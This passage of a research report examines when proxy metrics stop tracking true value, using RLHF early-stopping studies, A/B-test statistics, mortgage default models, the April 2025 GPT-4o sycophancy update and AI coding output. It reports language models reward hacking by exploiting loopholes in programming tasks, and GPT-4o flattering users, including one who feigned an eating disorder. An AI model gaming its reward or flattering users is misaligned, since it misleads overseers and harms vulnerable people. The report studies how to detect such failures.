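The last two columns differ because the reported rate also counts as healthy other kinds of fine-tuning jobs, which never fail in the simulator. A rule that stops every RLHF run, including all the healthy ones, therefore has a reported false alarm rate of only 64.5%. The last column is EvalStop's reported rate divided by 0.645, on the assumption that all of its false alarms occurred in RLHF runs.

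Precision also depends on how common failure is. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of failing RLHF runs from 20% to 80%, and precision stayed above 89% at the default noise level. But if only 5% of runs failed and the noise were 0.05, about 30% of the runs that EvalStop stopped would be failing, given the recall and false alarm rate in the table.

#### Why training loss doesn't help

In RLHF, the training loss, which the algorithm directly reduces, reflects progress on the learned reward, not on value. It levels off when the reward stops rising, whether the earlier gains came from better answers or from exploiting the reward model. Healthy and failing runs can therefore plateau at the same time.

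Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that stops a run when its loss has improved by less than 2% over three evaluations. The rule caught only 38.3% of the failing runs, and 57.0% of the runs it stopped were failing. Because 57.1% of all the RLHF runs were failing, a plateau in the loss provided no useful information. This result was almost inevitable, because the simulator makes the loss level off 50% to 70% of the way through training whether or not the run is failing. Real loss curves might be a little more informative.

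#### Healthy runs that level off

The simulator's healthy runs never level off, which makes EvalStop's task easier. If the true score is flat and the noise is independent, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of being in falling order, however small the noise. Over six evaluations, the chance of a false alarm is then about 52%. If the noise instead drifts, so that each error equals the previous one plus a random change, the chance for any three scores rises to one in four. Zhang and colleagues accept that errors correlated over time would probably cause more false alarms than their simulation did.

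The evaluation schedule also matters. Evaluating every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, but evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%. On the slower schedule, a run that peaks two thirds of the way through has only one evaluation left, but the rule requires two declines.

### Repeated runs with real models

Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on real training records. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) have since collected records that could be used for such a test in *SimHack*. They trained language models 325 times on programming problems with loopholes that let a model earn reward without solving the problem, and recorded the shares of correct and hacking answers at every step. They did not test EvalStop, but they plan to release the data, and the share of correct answers could serve as EvalStop's evaluation score.

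The onset also varies when researchers repeat the same training. Deng and colleagues defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploit a loophole. They ran each of eight training set-ups ten times and repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average. CHERRL's onsets each come from a single run, so two that are close together, such as steps 68 and 91, might come in the opposite order if the training were repeated.

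Definitions of onset also differ between experiments. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as hacking when answers that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or when the share of correct answers drops below half its original level. If 30% of answers exploit the loophole, 20% are correct and the rest are simply wrong, the model is hacking under this definition but not under Deng and colleagues'. An error of 20 steps in one experiment therefore can't be compared directly with the same error in another.

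Programming tasks offer a stronger measure of true value than a judge's opinion. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* measures final performance with the loophole closed, so a model can't score well by exploiting it. Most qualities people want from a recommender or a conversation have no equivalent test.

### From training runs to deployed proxies

A planted failure may be easier to find than a natural one. CHERRL's bonus is worth half the clean judge's scale, and each run has only one planted bias. A real judge might have several small biases that reinforce each other, and Wang and colleagues leave such combinations to future work. Their detector looks for a shortcut that becomes common in the text of the answers, so it might miss a gradual loss of accuracy in answers whose style stays the same.

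Rules designed for training runs can also behave differently on a deployed system. Suppose the recommender's operators raised an alarm whenever the monthly correlation between proxy and value fell twice in a row. If nothing had changed, they would get their first false alarm after about eight months on average, however many labels they collected each month. With the CUSUM described earlier, they would get it after about 118 months on average.

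Two declines mean more in a training run than in a deployed proxy's monthly correlations, because a healthy model's score should rise during training. An intact proxy's correlation with value is constant, so noise alone will make half of its measured monthly changes declines. Evaluations during training also run on schedule and can use the same questions each time, whereas the recommender's ratings may arrive weeks late and come only from users who chose to answer.

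## What deployed systems have shown

The strongest evidence from live platforms comes from large collections of A/B tests. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the current version of a system or a changed one, and the difference between the groups estimates the change's effect on each metric. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It states that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year.

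An analyst can plot each test's effect on the proxy against its effect on value. If the proxy works, changes that raise one should tend to raise the other. A plot of individual items can't show this, because items with high scores may differ from the rest in many ways, whereas each test's effects come from a change the platform made.

### How larger tests can make a proxy look weaker

Each test estimates both effects from the same users, so the errors in the two estimates are correlated. If chance puts more enthusiastic users in the group that gets the change, clicks and retention will both look better there, even if the change did nothing.

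Suppose that across many tests, the true effects on the proxy and on value each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The errors each have a standard deviation of e, and their correlation is 0.8.

1. The true effects add 0.3 to the covariance of the estimates, and the errors add 0.8e².
2. Each estimate has a variance of 1 + e².
3. The measured correlation is therefore (0.3 + 0.8e²)/(1 + e²).

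| Standard deviation of the errors | Users per test, relative to the first row | Measured correlation | Correlation of the estimated proxy effect with the true effect on value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0 | No limit | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a platform quadruples the size of its experiments, the measured correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.55. With 200 experiments before the increase and 200 after, a statistical test for a break at that date would detect one about 70% of the time, even though the proxy has not changed.

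A team that has to decide on a change from its proxy effect alone needs the quantity in the last column, which Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) call "proxy quality" in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*. In this example, it equals the true correlation divided by √(1 + e²), so the proxy becomes more useful while its measured correlation falls.

The direction of the bias depends on how correlated the errors are. If they were less correlated than the true effects, larger tests would make the proxy look stronger.

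Correlated errors can also hide a harmful proxy. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that users who click more may also convert more, but making items more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce conversions. If the true effects in this example had a correlation of −0.3, the measured correlation would be 0.58 when e is 2, 0.25 when e is 1 and −0.08 when e is 0.5. An analyst who saw this decline might conclude that a good proxy had stopped working, even though the true correlation had been negative throughout.

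### Separating true effects from errors

A simple check is to randomly reshuffle the users in past tests so that the "treatment" can have no effect. Sigerson and colleagues explain that any two metrics correlated among users will still appear strongly related across these placebo tests. In the example, the placebo correlation would be 0.8.

Bibaut and colleagues correct the bias by subtracting the errors' contribution. When e is 2, the estimates have a variance of 5 and a covariance of 3.5. From the variation among users, they estimate that errors account for 4 of the variance and 3.2 of the covariance. Subtracting these leaves the true figures, 1 and 0.3. This method assumes that users vary in much the same way in every test. Where they don't, a slower method leaves out one user at a time to separate the shared effect from individual noise.

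Researchers tried the correction on 96 comparisons from Netflix, using one short-term and one long-term metric. When they cut every test down to 1 million users, the uncorrected slope was about 50% larger than with 15 million. The correction reduced the median bias in the covariance by about 63%. They measured that bias against the corrected figure from the full tests, so the comparison shows that the method is consistent across test sizes but would miss any error it makes at every size.

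The analyst can also split each test's users into two random halves and compare the proxy effect in one half with the value effect in the other. Both halves received the same change, but their errors are independent, so only the true effects contribute to the covariance.

Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google fit a hierarchical model to 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system. The model treats each test's true effects as a draw from one normal distribution, then adds errors whose size and correlation come from that test's data. The errors in many of their proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the errors in the long-term outcome. In a simulated example, they set the true correlation at 0.2, the error correlation at 0.7 and the error variance at twice the variance of the true effects. The raw correlation there would be about 0.53.

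All these corrections remove bias but not noise. With 200 tests and an e of 2, the corrected covariance in the earlier example has a standard error of about 0.43, larger than the true covariance of 0.3. When e is 1, the standard error is 0.16. A platform with small tests may therefore be unable to tell a fair proxy from a useless one, even after correcting the bias.

The Google model also assumes that past and future tests come from the same distribution. If the proxy broke halfway through the record, the model would average the two periods. Tripuraneni and colleagues warn that the model may work poorly in rapidly changing settings. An analyst who suspects a break should fit the model separately to the tests before and after it.

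### What ordinary tests have found

The largest published comparison uses early measurements of the outcome as the proxy. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 changed versions from 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of data to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

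That figure makes the proxy look better than it is, because most versions had no detectable effect. The 63-day results were not significant for about 79% of versions, so always predicting "no effect" would have matched them about 79% of the time. The proxy's predictions were not significant for about 86.5% of versions. These shares differ by 7.5 points, so agreement can't have been higher than 92.5%, and at least one of the three published figures must be slightly wrong.

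Of the versions that a team would have launched based on the first 14 days, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none was significantly harmful at that point. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significant benefit at 63 days. But the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average, so the two readings share some of their errors, and a proxy of a different kind might do much worse.

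Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studied clicks as a proxy for plays in 15 Netflix tests with 50 changed versions. Clicks are not an early version of plays. The observed effects on clicks varied about 12 times as much as their standard error, but those on plays only twice as much, so even perfectly correlated errors could account for only about 0.04 of the measured correlation (1/12 × 1/2). The slope hardly changed when Chou split the users into halves, and the plot had no obvious bend.

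This is close to the test for a bend described earlier, and the proxy passed it. But 50 points from 15 tests can't rule out a moderate bend at the top, where there are few points.

Chou also ran simulations that show a danger in relying on the proxy alone. If a change affects the proxy but truly has no effect on value, a larger test makes the team more likely to launch it, because more users make the team surer that clicks rose. Chou recommends a weighted average of both effects, with more weight on value as tests grow. For the Netflix data, the best weight on plays rises from zero at about 2 million users per version to 48% at 5 million and about 90% at 25 million.

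Netflix also evaluates whole decision rules on past tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a comparison on 123 tests. The company then adopted a new proxy and calculated it for 257 tests. Cross-validation protects such comparisons from the optimizer's curse by evaluating each rule on tests that were not used to choose it.

#### Effects that change sign

Most of the workshop's participants thought that changes rarely help in the short run but harm in the long run, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Microsoft team that couldn't find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But they also list exceptions, which mostly involve content quality, pricing, and games that charge players too aggressively.

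In one experiment, Facebook removed several quality controls from the ranking of content shown to a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, with impressions up about 0.4%. After two years, it was less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's by three months.

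These reversals can happen without a break in the relationship between proxy and value. A team that repeated the Facebook test with the same users and the same ranking, and read it at one month, would get the wrong answer every time. The proxy fails for a particular kind of change, and a set of tests with few such changes will still show a good overall correlation. If a platform then starts running more tests of content quality, the overall correlation will fall because the mix of tests has changed.

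One participant described a more deliberate failure. Suppose engagement on day 7 has predicted engagement on day 60 in past tests. A team can raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but then it is no longer a good predictor of day-60 engagement.

Long tests also aren't a random sample. Teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction, so the tests that reach 60 days cover a narrow range of effects, with few observations where a tail breakdown would appear.

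### Mortgage scores under securitisation

In the years before the 2007 subprime crisis, investors and rating agencies relied on statistical models to predict which American mortgages would default. The proxy was the predicted chance of repayment, and the value was whether the borrower repaid. The models based their predictions on facts such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's price.

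In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue that securitisation, the sale of loans to investors, made predictions of loan default worse. A lender who keeps a loan has a reason to interview the borrower and check whether their job is secure. Investors can't verify what a lender learns this way, so they pay the same price with or without it, and a lender who sells its loans stops collecting it.

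In an invented example, 100 applicants have the same credit score. Of these, 80 are sound and have a 5% chance of default, while 20 are risky and have a 40% chance. A lender that checks applicants carefully rejects 15 of the risky ones, and 6 of the remaining 85 loans default, or 7.1%. If the lender stops checking and accepts everyone, 12 of 100 loans default, although no borrower's score or behaviour has changed. A model fitted to the earlier loans would still predict 7.1%.

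Rajan and colleagues tested their explanation on securitised subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006. They fitted a default model to the loans from 1997–2000, when securitisation was less common, and applied it to the later ones.

- The model predicted too few defaults from 2001 onwards, and the errors grew as securitisation increased.
- The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores or small deposits, for whom a lender's own impressions matter most. They were smaller for loans with full documents on income and assets.
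- As a placebo test, the researchers fitted a model to part of the earlier period and predicted defaults on loans issued in 1999 and 2000. The errors averaged about zero.
- Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Among borrowers with the same credit score, interest rates also became more alike.

The last result is direct evidence of the mechanism. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) conclude in the published version, *The failure of models that predict failure*, that lenders came to set rates using only the variables they reported to investors. The result is also a real-world example of the narrowing spread described earlier, because lenders' own judgements became more alike as the proxy got worse. The spread of outcomes adds little here, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome such as default follows directly from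 its average.

Falling house prices are the main rival explanation for the model's failure. They can't fully explain it, because the model already predicted too few defaults among loans issued from 2001 to 2004, while prices were still rising. Rajan and colleagues then refitted the model over a moving window and added the change in each state's house prices during the two years after each loan. About half of the prediction error remained. The adjustment helps explain the failure, but a lender in 2005 couldn't have made it because those later prices weren't yet known.

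Investors and rating agencies gave the most visible warnings. An index based on the cost of insuring top-rated subprime securities fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007. In November 2007, the rating agency S&P raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documents by about 60%, which suggests how large the errors had been. The loans of 2001–2004 had contained the signal for years, but defaults take time to occur, and few people had reason to compare them with an old model's predictions.

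The failure was a change over time, but it had no sharp date because securitisation grew gradually. The evidence matches most predictions of the mechanism set out earlier. It does not test the prediction about removal, because nobody made lenders start checking again while everything else stayed the same. It is still unclear how much of the error comes from lenders' incentives and how much from other trends in the same years. The data contain only securitised loans, so they include no comparison group of loans that lenders kept.

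### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The company gave two accounts of what had happened. In the first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it described how it had tested the update. The proxy was users' approval, in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the value was how well the answers served those users. Each source of evidence gave a different picture:

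| Evidence | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| User ratings | A new reward based on ratings weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check |
| Offline evaluations | Results looked good in general, but no evaluation for release tracked sycophancy |
| A/B tests | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off |

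OpenAI released the update because the measured results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Expert testers noticed a problem first but hadn't identified it as sycophancy. Users recognised it within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT responded with affirmations that celebrated hunger.

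The A/B tests couldn't have revealed the problem if they measured the same approval that the training rewarded. A flattering answer pleases the person who receives it, so testing on more users would only have made the positive result more certain, as in Chou's simulations.

A test may also be too small to reveal rare harm. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 goes badly wrong and always gets a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up. The approval rate would fall by 0.1 percentage points. With 10,000 rated conversations in each group, the difference between groups has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so nobody would notice the drop. But OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each had one conversation a week, 500,000 conversations would go wrong each week.

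Outsiders know almost exactly when the change happened, and the mechanism is plausible, but OpenAI published no figures for value at different levels of approval or for how widely value varied. Withdrawing the update removed the problem, but also reversed every other change it had made. OpenAI said that the update included user feedback, changes to memory and more recent data, and that these changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

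It is therefore unclear whether the ratings ever became a worse guide to value. Users may have rated flattery highly from the start, with little effect until OpenAI gave their ratings more weight in training. In that case, the flaw was constant and stronger optimisation exposed it. Alternatively, the changes to memory or data may have altered what users were rating. To separate these explanations, OpenAI could train versions with and without each change, then ask independent experts to judge old and new answers with the same approval rate.

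### Coding activity and delivered software

Companies often judge AI coding tools by how much more code their developers write. The proxy here is coding activity, such as the number of commits (saved changes to a program), and the value is useful software that reaches people.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with data on their use of AI tools. They matched developers and compared their activity before and after adoption. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative effect reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

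The increase was much smaller at later stages of development. According to MIT Sloan, developers worked on 50% more projects and produced 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a 20% rise in releases and 741% more lines of code, so the size of the gap depends on the version or measure used. If commits rose 180% and releases rose 30%, releases per commit fell by more than half (1.3/2.8 = 0.46 of the earlier level).

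Developers adopted the tools at different times, so a seasonal effect or a change at GitHub is an unlikely explanation. But developers may adopt a tool just as they begin an ambitious project, which would raise their activity anyway. Matching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Three explanations fit the gap, and they have different implications for anyone using commits as a proxy.

#### Diminishing returns

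Developers may do their most valuable work first and use the extra capacity for minor improvements and side projects. Each additional commit would then still add value, but less than the one before. The same relationship might have held before AI among unusually active developers. Comparing developers from before and after AI who made equal numbers of commits would test this.

#### A bottleneck elsewhere

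Code has to pass review, testing and other steps before release, and people still do much of that work. Demirer and colleagues favour this explanation. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other.

To see what this implies, suppose that output depends equally on coding and on human work, combined with the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25:

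output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding rises to 2.8 times its old level and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%. A gap close to the observed one can therefore appear even if every line of code is as good as before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes the strain on reviewers at one company with a "2x" mandate, where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval). The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer from start to finish than others.

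#### A broken proxy

A commit may no longer represent the same amount of useful work. If the figures for commits and lines of code describe the same developers, the average commit is now three times as long (8.41/2.8). At the company with the mandate, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for others. Counting commits or pull requests as fixed units of work would be misleading.

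At that company, AI-written pull requests were merged at the same rate as others, after allowing for author, month and size. This is weaker evidence of unchanged quality than it would be if review had stayed the same. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

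An invented example shows how this can hide a decline. Suppose human reviewers accept 90% of sound changes and 20% of faulty ones, while changes without human review are accepted 95% of the time regardless of quality. If 10% of changes are faulty and humans review 89% of all changes, the overall acceptance rate is 84%. The rate is still 84% if 15% are faulty and humans review only 68%.

Similar problems affect open-source software. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help were closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. The extra rounds could mean that the code is worse, or only that reviewers are more suspicious of it.

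Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Total usage is a closer measure of value than the number of releases, but people have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from an older one and leave the total unchanged.

The case is unresolved, and more than one explanation is probably true. Adding reviewers to randomly chosen teams would help distinguish them. If releases caught up with coding activity, the bottleneck would be the main cause. If reviewers mostly rejected the waiting code, the proxy would be at fault. If they accepted it and users barely noticed the difference, diminishing returns would be the best explanation. In the meantime, a blind audit of a fixed number of changes from each month would provide labels that don't depend on the company's review process.

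### Why published failures can't give a false alarm rate

The first warnings in the three cases came from investors, expert testers and researchers with separate data on releases, not from a falling correlation between proxy and value. In each case, something had also changed how high scores came about. Lenders stopped checking borrowers, OpenAI trained on a new reward, and developers handed much of their writing to AI. None of these changes is simply a stricter ranking of the same candidates, so the arithmetic of selection would have been a poor guide to what followed.

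But people wrote about the mortgage models and GPT-4o because those systems had failed. Sigerson and colleagues suspect that even reversals in A/B tests get too much attention in the literature because they are more interesting than unsurprising results. In the earlier example of 100 monitored proxies, the alarm correctly flagged about three and wrongly flagged nine or ten. If researchers published only the three real failures, the alarm would appear to have been right every time.

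Expert testers at OpenAI had justified doubts about the April update, but this one case doesn't show whether such doubts should stop a release. Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. Without knowing how often testers had similar doubts about the others, nobody can say how many good updates would have been blocked if such doubts always stopped a release.

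Collections of ordinary tests are a useful counterweight, but they have limits too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found no harmful launches in 200 tests, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The study also provides little evidence about changes the company stopped before day 63.

An operator can measure part of the false alarm rate directly. Reshuffling the users in past tests produces thousands of cases in which nothing changed, so any alarm among them is false. This method counts only false alarms caused by sampling noise. To learn how often a new season, a reworded survey or a different mix of users sets off an alarm, the operator has to record every alarm and what the investigation found.
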